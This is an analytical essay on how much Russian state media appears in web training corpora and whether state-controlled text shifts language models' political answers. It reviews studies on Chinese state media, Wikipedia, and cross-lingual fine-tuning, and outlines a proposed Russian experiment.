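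The researchers then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to suggest web addresses for each outlet, checked them by hand, and corrected them where they could. This gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets. They searched FineWeb, which holds English pages collected from 2013 to mid-2025, and FineWeb-2, which holds pages in other languages up to mid-2024. They kept all pages whose domains matched an address on the list, which came to 79 million pages in English and 39 million in other languages.

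The last column of this table multiplies the two columns before it.

| Language of the pages | All pages | From state media | Controlled share of state media | Controlled state media as a share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94% | 0.94% |
| Ukrainian | 53 million | 0.8% | 16% | 0.13% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 60% | 4.7% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 75% | 0.15% |

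State media make up similar shares of Russian and Ukrainian text, but government-controlled outlets are about seven times as common in Russian. The strong support for Ukraine that Chupilkin found in Ukrainian-language ratings is therefore unlikely to come mainly from Ukrainian government-controlled outlets. Ukraine's private media and its independent public broadcaster are more likely sources.

State media makes up a high share of Belarusian text partly because there is little other text in the language. Russian has about 7 million state media pages, over 40 times as many as Belarusian, but they are spread among hundreds of millions of shops, forums, blogs and other sites.

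The Russian figure covers every government that publishes in Russian. Belarus is probably the largest source after Russia. Its outlets have 852,000 pages in languages other than English, and at most about 164,000 of those are in Belarusian, since that is the total for state media from all countries. Most of the rest are probably in Russian, in which case Belarus supplies around a tenth of the Russian-language state media pages.

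Russia's outlets have 6.22 million pages in FineWeb-2, more than any other country's, and all of these outlets are state-controlled. The pages include some from Arabic, Spanish and other foreign-language services. Even if every page were in Russian, they would make up 0.9% of the Russian text.

Russia's outlets also have 8.26 million pages in English, about a tenth of all English state media pages and second only to those of the United States. Since state media make up 0.2–0.6% of each English crawl, Russia's outlets supply roughly 0.02–0.06% of the English text. These corpora therefore contain Russian state media in both languages, but its share of the text is probably more than ten times as high in Russian. The propaganda explanation for the language gap requires such a difference, but the difference does not show that a share below 1% is enough to change a model's answers.

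### Why 1% may be too low for political questions

Most web pages have nothing to do with politics. A model's answer about Crimea probably depends more on training text about Crimea and similar subjects than on recipes and product listings. The researchers acknowledge that state media's share of news pages would be a more appropriate measure, but they did not calculate it.

About 100 of every 10,000 Russian pages come from state media. If half of those 100 are about politics, state media's share of all political pages depends on how many of the other 9,900 are political.

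| Assumed share of other pages about politics | Political pages from other sites | Political pages from state media | State media share of political pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 50 | 34% |
| 3% | 297 | 50 | 14% |
| 10% | 990 | 50 | 5% |

Only the 1% overall share was measured, and the other values are assumptions. If a fifth of state media pages were political instead of half, the 14% in the middle row would fall to 6%. In all these cases, though, state media are several times more common among political pages than among Russian pages in general.

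The count also misses state media text on other sites. ISW's *The Kremlin's Expanding Media Conglomerate* (2026), from an American think tank that studies the war, reports that Russian agencies and broadcasters supply news and video to smaller foreign outlets under cooperation agreements. When a local newspaper reprints an article from TASS, the state news agency, the wording stays the same but the page has the newspaper's address, so matching by domain doesn't count it as state media.

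Copying of state media by other Russian-language sites may matter more for Russian answers. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) lists the largest sources in a news archive from Common Crawl, whose web crawls also supply FineWeb. In the first half of 2023, the largest Russian-language source was mirtesen.ru, a platform for blogs and shared articles. It had just over a million pages, making it the third-largest source across all languages. Nobody has published a figure for how much of its content repeats state media.

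The address list may have gaps. The researchers list the sites that supplied articles for their comparison of Russian and Ukrainian coverage. These include tass.com, the English site of TASS, with 50,191 English articles, but not tass.ru, the agency's much older Russian site. If the full address list also omits tass.ru, the 1.0% excludes the Russian-language articles of one of Russia's largest news agencies.

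Private outlets can also repeat the government's account. Since March 2022, spreading what the authorities consider false information about the army has been a crime in Russia, so news sites there have a strong reason to use official wording, whoever owns them. State Media Monitor has a category for private companies that a government has captured, but it doesn't count other private sites as state media, even if they follow the official line closely.

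Matching passages of text instead of web addresses would find the copies. Waight and colleagues did this for Chinese, but no equivalent study of Russian training text appears to have been published. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) makes such a study possible for news text. It made 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive searchable by exact phrase, including about 88 million in Russian, and kept duplicates so that researchers could follow a text from site to site. A researcher could search for distinctive sentences from RIA Novosti and count how often they appear on other sites. *Infini-News* also labels each article by topic, so its Russian political articles could supply real numbers for a news-only version of the table above.

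### Why 1% may overstate the influence

A page from a state-controlled site doesn't necessarily contain propaganda. The Russian-language articles in the researchers' comparison include 1,762 from RIA Novosti's sports site and 922 from its property site, together about 9% of the total. Another 1,802 come from InoSMI, which publishes Russian translations of foreign newspaper articles. InoSMI's editors can favour articles that suit the government, but the wording comes from foreign journalists.

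Developers also filter web text before training, which could raise or lower the share of state media. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes another large multilingual corpus, compares Spanish models trained on pages with high, low and random quality scores. The model trained on low-scoring pages did clearly worse, so developers have good reason to remove such pages. News agency copy is edited prose and would probably survive a quality filter, but a filter for educational material might remove much of it.

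These counts include repeats, because the same article can appear in many crawls and the English corpus is deduplicated only within each crawl. Keeping one copy of each web address cuts the 79 million English state media pages to 21 million, but the 39 million in other languages only to 37 million. If Russia's pages follow the average, its 8.26 million English pages come from about 2.2 million distinct addresses, and its 6.22 million other pages from about 5.9 million. Training on the full corpora would then include a typical English article from RT nearly four times, but a typical Russian one from RIA Novosti about once.

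### Independent publishers have left the English crawls

In the English corpus, the controlled share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This does not mean that the English web is now full of propaganda. Multiplying the published percentages by the size of each crawl gives the approximate number of pages.

| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 215 million | 197 million |
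| Independent state media | 474,000 | 21,000 |
| Controlled state media | 299,000 | 348,000 |

Controlled pages increased by about a sixth between the two crawls, while independent pages fell by more than 95%. The change was uneven, with controlled pages more than doubling in late 2016 while independent ones held steady. The controlled share began its steep rise in 2024, after independent publishers had begun telling crawlers to stay away. Publishers do this by listing the crawlers they want to exclude in a file called robots.txt. In 2023, OpenAI and Google announced ways to opt out of AI training, and many publishers then added Common Crawl's crawler to that file.

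The labels account for part of the 93%. The researchers applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The change affects about 9 million American pages, more than the total for Russia's outlets in English, so a high controlled share in English does not measure Russian influence.

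Nothing comparable is known for Russian, because FineWeb-2 groups its pages by language instead of crawl date and the researchers give no yearly figures. The controlled share could hardly have risen much anyway, because independent state media account for only 4% of the Russian-language state media pages. The count does not cover private and exiled outlets, such as Meduza, which matter more for the balance of Russian text. If these outlets blocked crawlers while RIA Novosti did not, Russian training text would shift towards the government's account without any change in the controlled share.

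The news archive provides only limited evidence. Its yearly total fell from 201.9 million articles in 2022 to 120.3 million in 2025, according to *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* (2026), the description that accompanies the data. Lazzaroni and colleagues describe the five largest languages, including Russian, as stable at millions of articles a month. That description is too imprecise to show whether the Russian total held steady, since Russian averages about 760,000 articles a month over the whole period. Even if the total was stable, the outlets supplying it could have changed. The archive records the site and date of each article, so counting articles from the main independent and state-controlled Russian outlets by year would answer the question.

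### What Russian developers disclose

Older Russian models came with a short list of sources. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) describes 13 models from SaluteDevices, a Sberbank group company. Their news text came from the websites Lenta and Gazeta, the private news agency Interfax, and Taiga, a collection of Russian texts for language research. Yandex also used Taiga for its 2022 model YaLM-100B, along with web pages, Wikipedia and other sources. Neither description gives the share of text from each news outlet.

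Russian researchers have relied on a few news collections for years, including one taken directly from a state agency:

| Collection | Contents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| RIA | About 1 million articles from RIA Novosti | 2010–2014 |
| Lenta | More than 800,000 articles from Lenta.ru | 1999–2019 |
| Newspaper part of the Russian National Corpus | Seven outlets in roughly equal shares, including RIA Novosti, Izvestia and Komsomolskaya Pravda | 2000s to 2014 |

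*Importance of Copying Mechanism for News Headline Generation* (2019) trains headline-writing models on the RIA collection, and *Building Russian Benchmark for Evaluation of Information Retrieval Models* (2025) still includes that collection in a test of search systems. *Russian Natural Language Generation* (2020) builds a small standard dataset for language models from sentences in the Lenta collection. *Tracing cultural diachronic semantic shifts in Russian using word embeddings* (2019) combines Lenta with the newspaper corpus to study how word meanings change.

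These collections do little to explain how current models describe the war. They all end before the full-scale invasion of 2022, and RIA and Lenta together contain fewer than 2 million articles, compared with 699 million Russian pages in FineWeb-2. Much of their text also predates a change in editorial control, so it would be a mistake to treat everything from either site as one political voice. Vladimir Putin dissolved the old RIA Novosti in December 2013 and put its successor under Dmitry Kiselyov, a state television presenter, so four of the five years in the RIA collection come from the earlier agency, which was also state-owned but under different management. Lenta.ru's owner dismissed its editor in March 2014, and most of the journalists left, some to found Meduza.

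*GigaChat Family* (2025) gives more detail about the web text used to train a newer model. It reports using Common Crawl pages from 2017 to 2023, so the text includes nearly two years of the full-scale war. After filtering, the web text contains 4.4 trillion tokens, 26% Russian and 64% English. The GigaChat team used classifiers to find educational and "high-value informational content", but does not name news outlets or say how much news remained.

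The team also reports that training went through the web text about 1.3 times on average, and through a set of better sources, including books, academic articles and Wikipedia, about twice. This gave the web text less weight than its size alone would suggest. Without a breakdown of that text by site, nobody outside the company can estimate how much state media GigaChat was trained on.

Less is public about YandexGPT, the family of models behind Yandex's Alice. The GigaChat team, which works for a competitor, complains that YandexGPT and Cotype, a model from the telecoms group MTS, lack transparency about their training. There appears to be no published count of state media in Taiga or in the Russian part of CulturaX, another multilingual corpus used to train models. The 1.0% figure describes one corpus, and developers who choose or filter their text differently could have a much higher or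 lower share.

### How the two governments' media describe Crimea

The effect of state media also depends on its content. The researchers compared 246,984 articles from Russian state-controlled outlets with 22,017 from Ukrainian ones, some in English and the rest in the countries' own languages. Language models extracted factual claims from each article and rewrote each one to make sense on its own. The researchers then grouped similar claims into topics.

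The Russian articles in English outnumbered the Ukrainian ones by 53 to 1, and more than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contained claims from the Russian side only. Russian outlets wrote for foreigners about subjects as distant as Edward Snowden's asylum and the civil war in Libya, while Ukrainian outlets mostly wrote about Ukraine.

Russian and Ukrainian coverage of Crimea often described the same event in incompatible terms. One Russian claim is that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one is that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Both come from English-language articles, so a model can encounter this contrast in wording in English as well as in Russian.

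Articles in the two countries' own languages were more evenly matched, with 31,000 in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian. Almost all the topics had claims from both sides, but the emphasis differed. Russian outlets supplied 96% of the claims about the bridge Russia built to Crimea, and reported construction milestones and economic benefits. Ukrainian outlets wrote about damage to archaeological sites and shipping. They also supplied 68% of the claims about the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, which Russia has banned as extremist.

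Russian and Ukrainian outlets also covered different parts of the dispute over Crimea's water supply. After Ukraine closed the canal that carried water to the peninsula, Russian outlets reported on the shortage there and plans for desalination, while Ukrainian outlets focused on infrastructure on the mainland.

This is good evidence that the two governments' outlets give different accounts, but it does not show what a model learns about Crimea from the average Russian-language page. The comparison leaves out exiled Russian journalists and Ukrainian news sites that publish in Russian. In the native-language part, a model translated the claims into English as it extracted them, which may have removed differences in wording.

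About half the Russian-language articles came from sites belonging to one organisation, Rossiya Segodnya. A model could learn the organisation's phrases more easily because they recur across many articles, while independent writers would express the opposite view in more varied language. Researchers would need training experiments, rather than page counts, to find out whether this kind of repetition affects political answers.

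### Persuasive language in Wikipedia

State media can also reach a model through Wikipedia articles that cite them. A count by domain misses this route as well. Li, Panasyuk and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Uncovering Differences in Persuasive Language in Russian versus English Wikipedia*, collected 22,046 topics whose articles linked to known Russian state-sponsored news sites, and compared the Russian and English versions of the articles.

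GPT-4 answered 12 questions about each paragraph, such as whether it contained emotionally charged words, and then extracted the passages its answers were based on. An article's score is roughly the share of its words that are in those passages, so a 1,000-word article with 120 words in them scores about 0.12.

The average was 0.116 in Russian and 0.137 in English, so Russian Wikipedia was slightly less persuasive by this measure, even on subjects chosen for their links to Russian state media. The difference was small compared with the variation between articles, which had a standard deviation of about 0.18 in each language.

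Scores for individual subjects differed much more. The article on the Russian occupation of Kherson scored 0.95 in Russian and 0.65 in English. An article on violence between Israelis and Palestinians in 2015–2016 scored 0.45 in Russian and 0.86 in English. To check whether GPT-4 judged the two languages differently, the researchers also scored translations. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the Russian articles and their English translations was 0.85, while agreement between the Russian articles and the original English articles was only 0.29. Most of the difference therefore came from what the articles said.

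The scores do not measure which side an article favours. An article that strongly condemns the occupation of Kherson could score as high as one that celebrates it. The highest Russian score, 0.98 for an article on the war's environmental damage, also suggests that GPT-4 marked too much text as persuasive, since that score means it marked almost every word. A link to a state site does not show that the article accepts the site's account, because editors often cite such sites for what Russian officials have said. Reading a sample of those citations would show how often Russian articles repeat the government's claims as fact rather than attributing them.

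## Does state media in training data cause state-friendly answers?

The best evidence that state media in training data can cause state-friendly answers comes from Chinese. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), reports six linked studies that followed Chinese state text from web corpora into models' answers, then looked for a similar pattern in 37 other countries, not including Russia. The researchers accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

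### State wording in Chinese training text

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media, meaning text that the state wrote or selected. One holds about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central authorities, and the other about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million pages. They split every document into overlapping five-word sequences, scored how similar two documents' sequences were from 0 to 1, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold and judged that 86% and 95% involved copying, from each other or from a shared source.

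About 3.1 million Chinese pages, or 1.64%, matched state wording. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, up to 15 times the overall rate. Pages about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machinery maker's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, often because official phrases had spread across the Chinese web. The 1.0% share for Russian comes from a count by web address, a method that would have missed most of the Chinese matches.

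A match shows that a page shares the state's wording, but not how the page uses it. A blog post that quotes a party resolution to mock it would also match.

To test whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also been trained on state-coordinated media, the researchers picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished such media from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as from a set of common phrases in other web text.

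Party slogans are formulaic, so a model might guess the ending without having seen it. The researchers tested this by looking up each phrase's opening in a sample of about 9.5 million Chinese web pages. The opening had only one continuation for 6% of the state phrases, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, which include standard website disclaimers. The state phrases were therefore, if anything, harder to guess. This is good evidence that the companies trained on such text, but a model can recite a slogan and still describe the party critically.

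### Training a model on state news

The third study carries most of the causal weight, because it is the only one in which the researchers changed the training text themselves. They used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued the pretraining of separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that followed government scripts
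- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length only, with state-coordinated text removed

They then fine-tuned every copy, and the original model, on the same 6,706 examples, mostly in English, so that all of them could answer questions. Each model answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If a copy's extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would usually have chosen that copy's answers between 42% and 58% of the time.

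After 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o chose the new answer almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens, so the added text totalled at most about 3.3 million tokens. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples show the difference.

| Added training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | China is an autocratic country |
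| General web pages | China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | China is not autocratic and has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | China is not autocratic and is a democracy |

The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. If every answer had become only slightly more favourable, the figure would have been 100%. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again produced the largest rise in positive answers. They reached the same conclusion with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Translating the fine-tuning examples into Chinese weakened the effect, which suggests that later training in a language can offset some of what the model learned earlier.

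The effect was mostly specific to China, since answers about other countries changed much less. Answers about China also became more favourable in English, though less than in Chinese. Among the other languages tested, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, which matches how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese.

The chart for this test includes Russian, but the paper gives no number for it and describes the effect as weaker outside the languages with similar writing systems. The questions were about China, so the result does not show how Russian state media affect answers about Russia. Ukrainian shares most of its alphabet and many word fragments with Russian, so if shared tokens determine how far an effect spreads, Russian state text should influence answers in Ukrainian more than answers in English. Any such influence must be weaker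 than that of Ukrainian text, because Chupilkin's ratings leaned most strongly towards Ukraine in Ukrainian.

#### Does the experiment resemble real training?

An anonymous referee for the journal objected that state text is a small part of the enormous mixture used to train commercial models, whereas this experiment trained a small model on almost nothing else. Waight and colleagues replied that the experiment is only suggestive, and that state text is not a small part of Chinese web text about leaders and institutions. They also acknowledge that text used late in training tends to influence a model more, which would exaggerate the effect.

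The objection is a good reason not to apply the 80% figure to ChatGPT. It weakens the comparison between the three sets less, because each copy was trained on its own set at the same late stage and in the same quantity.

That comparison has a different weakness because the researchers did not match the general web pages by topic. Those pages probably contained much less politics, which may explain their smaller effect better than the absence of state control does. Scripted and unscripted news are better matched, but both came from state-controlled newspapers. The experiment therefore shows that scripting adds to the effect of state-controlled news, but not what effect independent Chinese political journalism would have had.

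### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers first tested this in a preregistered experiment with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared the translated answers in blinded pairs. On 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time.

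On 191 questions about other countries and their leaders, the assistants chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance. But most assistants preferred the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English one on others, so language may still have affected answers about countries other than China.

The researchers extended the test to more models, using language models as judges. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and in 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus and 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet. For both companies, the share was higher for the larger, more capable model.

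This part of the research did include questions about Russia, including its institutions and leaders from Lenin to Putin, but only in Chinese and English. On Russia and North Korea, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, and the lower figure is barely above chance. Sympathetic coverage of Moscow in Chinese media is a more likely explanation for this gap than Russian-language text. It would also fit Chupilkin's finding that ratings of the war were slightly more favourable to Russia in Mandarin than in Russian.

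Researchers can ask more pointed questions than ordinary users do, so the fifth study used 822 real ChatGPT prompts from WildChat, a public collection, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese.

The researchers estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat opened with Chinese politics. In about half of those they sampled, the user asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, so a favourable slant could end up in text that the user passes on to others.

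### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Two GPT and two Claude models answered about 134 questions on each of 37 countries, once in the national language and once in English. A language model then judged which answer was more favourable to the country. The researchers compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

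The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in that country's language was more favourable than the answer in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was more favourable.

To check whether models are simply blander or more polite in some languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, and the relationship with press freedom largely disappeared. The original pattern held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially in the Claude models, which the researchers attribute to Claude's tendency to avoid judging politicians.

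These models are old, and Waight and colleagues have repeated several of the studies on current ones for a companion website. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. The countries follow this pattern very closely, but a correlation does not measure how large the differences are. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* shows the same relationship for GPT-5.5.

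The added country is probably China, which was not among the original 37. The study requires that at least 70% of a language's speakers live in one country, and about 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, according to the paper's supplement. This is an inference from the rule, and the website's method page, *Cross-National Audit*, still gives the number as 37.

Current models also completed state phrases much more often than the older ones, and all of them remained more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable in both languages.

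### Why the result may not carry over to Russian

The 70% rule lets the researchers link text in a language to one government's control of the media. The rule almost certainly excluded Russia, because Russian easily meets their other conditions. It is a national language with plenty of text online, and models translate it well. Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and several other former Soviet republics are among the 37 countries, but the models answered in those countries' own languages, not Russian.

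Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Russian state media plausibly meet the first two conditions, but Russian is plentiful in training data and widely used outside Russia. By their reasoning, state media should influence models less in Russian than in, say, Turkmen.

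A nonpolitical test in the supplement supports this reasoning. The researchers asked models in 56 languages when children should receive particular vaccines, and compared the answers with 59 countries' official schedules. They focused on doses where a country's schedule differs from the American one, because the models gave the American schedule most often in every language. GPT-4o gave the local answer about 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and almost 17% of the time for one with 98%. Russia was among the countries, but the paper reports no separate result for it.

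Dilution of this kind could explain why Chupilkin's ratings in Russian were close to the average for all languages.

### Other explanations for the gap

Chinese authors may write favourably about China without any instruction from the state. The researchers describe separating this from state influence as their main task. As evidence of state influence, they report that scripted news changed Llama's opinions more than other Chinese text did. They also compare countries. Patriotic writing exists in countries with a free press too, but answers in those countries' languages were not more favourable than answers in English.

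This is a reasonable reply, but press freedom is correlated with other influences on what people write. A government that controls newspapers may also imprison bloggers, and it can shape what people sincerely believe. Censorship makes the remaining text more favourable to the government even if the training data contains no state media. The evidence from the 37 countries therefore better supports the broad claim that government control of the media affects models' answers than the narrow claim that pages published by state outlets do. The distinction matters for Russian because removing RIA Novosti from a corpus would not restore the articles that censorship kept journalists in Russia from writing.

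Translation is a less convincing explanation. The judges saw each pair twice, once in each language, so awkward phrasing would not always have counted against the same answer. In the 37-country study, the results for the Claude models were somewhat weaker when the pairs appeared in the national language, but the differences between countries remained.

The model judges do not appear to have created the pattern either. The researchers had people label a sample of the comparisons in the fourth study and used those labels to correct for the judges' errors. This correction changed the estimates little. Judging Claude's answers with GPT-4o instead of Claude 3 Opus also gave very similar results.

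Fine-tuning is harder to rule out. If models learned in English to be frank about authoritarian governments, and this carried over only partly to Chinese, their answers in Chinese would be more favourable even if state media had no effect. This cannot explain the results of the Llama experiment, because every copy received the same fine-tuning, but it could explain part of the gap in commercial models. The researchers point out that fine-tuning affects the whole model and could have erased differences between languages, and that it evidently did not. However, the presence of a gap after fine-tuning does not show that it began earlier.

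Evidence from English suggests that models can develop political leanings before fine-tuning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) compared the stances in three open models' training text with the models' own stances on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. For the base version of OLMo 3, which had not been fine-tuned, it was 0.91 to 0.92.

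A correlation of 0.88 makes the result sound more decisive than it is. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the correlation for Pythia, one of the three models, was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The pretraining collections were also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that each model would probably have matched another model's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not a cause. They studied only English, so they could not test whether differences between two languages' training texts lead to different answers.

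### The equivalent experiment in Russian

The ideal test would be to train a large model from scratch twice, once with Russian state media and once without. Waight and colleagues considered this too expensive for Chinese, and it would be no cheaper for Russian. The practical alternative is to continue pretraining an existing model, and using Llama 2 13B would allow a direct comparison with the Chinese results. Separate copies could be trained on four sets of Russian text.

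| Added text | What it would test |
|---|---|
| State-controlled outlets, such as RIA Novosti | The influence of the government's account |
| Independent and exiled outlets, such as Meduza | The influence of Russian political journalism outside state control |
| Russian-language editions of Ukrainian news sites | The influence of the opposing side's account in the same language |
| General Russian pages without state wording | The influence of extra Russian text of any kind |

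Articles from the independent outlets would provide the comparison that the Chinese experiment lacked. Many of these outlets oppose the Kremlin, so they are not a neutral standard, but their opposition allows a more specific prediction. If the articles' content affects the answers, state articles should move them towards the Kremlin's positions and independent articles should move them away. If both moved the answers towards the Kremlin's positions, the cause would more likely be something that the two kinds of Russian text share.

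The researchers would need to match the news articles closely by event and date. Exiled journalists write more about repression and military losses, while state agencies publish more on construction projects and official meetings. Without matching, the researchers could mistake a difference in subject for a difference in political line.

Researchers should also vary the share of state articles in the training data. One copy of the model could learn from state articles alone, as in the Chinese experiment, and others from randomly ordered mixtures in which such articles make up 20%, 5% or 1% of the Russian text. If the effect appeared only in the copy trained entirely on state articles, it would be a poor explanation for how commercial models behave.

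Every copy would then receive the same fine-tuning and answer the same questions in Russian, English and Ukrainian. The questions should cover the war, Crimea and political leaders, with a control set on countries that Russian media seldom discuss. The result that matters for the language gap is

change in the gap = change in the Russian answers − change in the English answers

Suppose a model's agreement with pro-Russian statements starts at 3.0 out of 10 in both languages, and training on state articles raises it to 5.0 in Russian and 4.0 in English. The training has made the model more pro-Russian in both languages but has opened a gap of only one point between them. A study that tested only Russian would report a two-point effect and could mistake all of it for a gap between the languages.

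Training several copies on each set, with the articles in a different random order each time, would show how much the results vary by chance. Human judges who do not know which copy wrote an answer should check at least a sample of the model judge's decisions.

Even a clear result would show only how Russian state media can affect a small model. Repeating the phrase test on current commercial models would help connect the result to them. Researchers could collect phrases typical of RIA Novosti and of Meduza, give the models the first half of each phrase, and count how many they complete correctly. This needs no access to companies' training data and would show whether the models have memorised more phrases from one outlet than the other.

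## Does fine-tuning shift political answers equally in every language?

Companies mostly try to correct a political slant by fine-tuning the model rather than retraining it from scratch. Most fine-tuning examples are in English, so the correction carries over to Russian answers only to the extent that the model handles the two languages in the same way.

If a model represents "the state should own the railways" in much the same way in English and Russian, training it to reject the English sentence should make it reject the Russian one too. But training on English examples could have little effect on associations that only Russian prompts bring out, such as the stock phrases of Russian political commentary.

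Even if fine-tuning in one language shifted a model's answers equally in another, it would not close an existing gap between the two. Suppose a model's agreement with pro-Russian statements averages 3.0 out of 10 in English and 4.0 in Russian, and training in English lowers the English average by one point. An equal shift in Russian would leave the averages at 2.0 and 3.0, still one point apart.

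| Invented data | English after training | Russian after training | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian answers shift equally | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Russian answers shift half as much | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Russian answers do not shift | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The gap between Russian and English answers narrows only if fine-tuning shifts the Russian answers more than the English ones. A developer could therefore make a model more resistant to propaganda in both languages and still widen the gap.

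### Training in English moved answers in five languages

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), Weeber, Ceron and Padó trained two models on English political statements and tested them in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The models had to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are questionnaires that match voters with parties.

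They began with 15 models and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when a statement was reworded or negated, or when the order of the options was swapped. Before any political training, these six models' overall left–right positions did not differ significantly between English and the other four languages. Their positions on single issues did differ. For example, the models favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

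Similar answers in five languages could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all of them, or separate opinions that happen to agree. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues changed the opinions in English and checked whether answers in the other languages changed too. They used direct preference optimisation, in which each training example has a question and two answers, one marked as preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

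The training examples came from party manifestos in seven English-speaking countries. The researchers sampled 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements and used each one twice, with the answer options in both orders, for a total of 20,000 examples. In the left-wing version, the preferred answers agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. The right-wing version reversed this. They applied each version to Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, and Llama 3.1 8B.

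Fine-tuning moved the answers in the intended direction on most issues in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger because both models started further from that end of the scale. After fine-tuning, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama showed one, on the welfare state, after the right-wing training.

This is good evidence that political opinions can carry over from English. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that they shift "almost uniformly", because finding no significant difference does not show that the shifts are equal. Some issues also had few statements, such as migration with 16 and law and order with 19, so the tests could easily have missed a modest difference.

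The training did affect the languages unequally in another way. This table gives the share of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed.

| Prompt language | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| French | 98.1% | 86.5% |

The comparison is rough, because the first column averages six models and the second averages the four trained versions of two models. But the drop is much smaller in English than in the other languages. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models trained only on English examples may sometimes have answered in English when asked in another language, and the study's scoring would not recognise those answers. Refusals are another possible explanation.

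### Would the same training reach Russian?

All five languages in that experiment are Western European and have plenty of training text. Parties in those countries argue about taxes, welfare and migration in broadly similar terms. Russian writing about the war has its own vocabulary, and some of its central claims, such as the "denazification" of Ukraine, have no counterpart in a British or Canadian manifesto. A model's opinion about corporate taxes could transfer from English to Russian even if its opinion about the 2014 revolution in Ukraine did not.

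Weeber and colleagues expect a model's answers in a language with little training text to resemble its English answers, because the model has little else to draw on. By that reasoning, Russian has enough text that a model's answers in it could differ from its English ones. But German and French also have enough text, and fine-tuning shifted the answers in those languages along with the English ones.

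In the Chinese experiment described earlier, answers about China were still more favourable in Chinese than in English after mostly English fine-tuning, which is another reason for caution.

Weeber and colleagues summarise two related studies that include non-Western languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) used English examples to reduce social bias and toxic language, and found no systematic difference between Western and non-Western languages in how well the reductions carried over. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) fine-tuned three models on text in Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian, then measured changes in cultural values in twelve languages. The training language had little effect, but the size of the change varied by test language.

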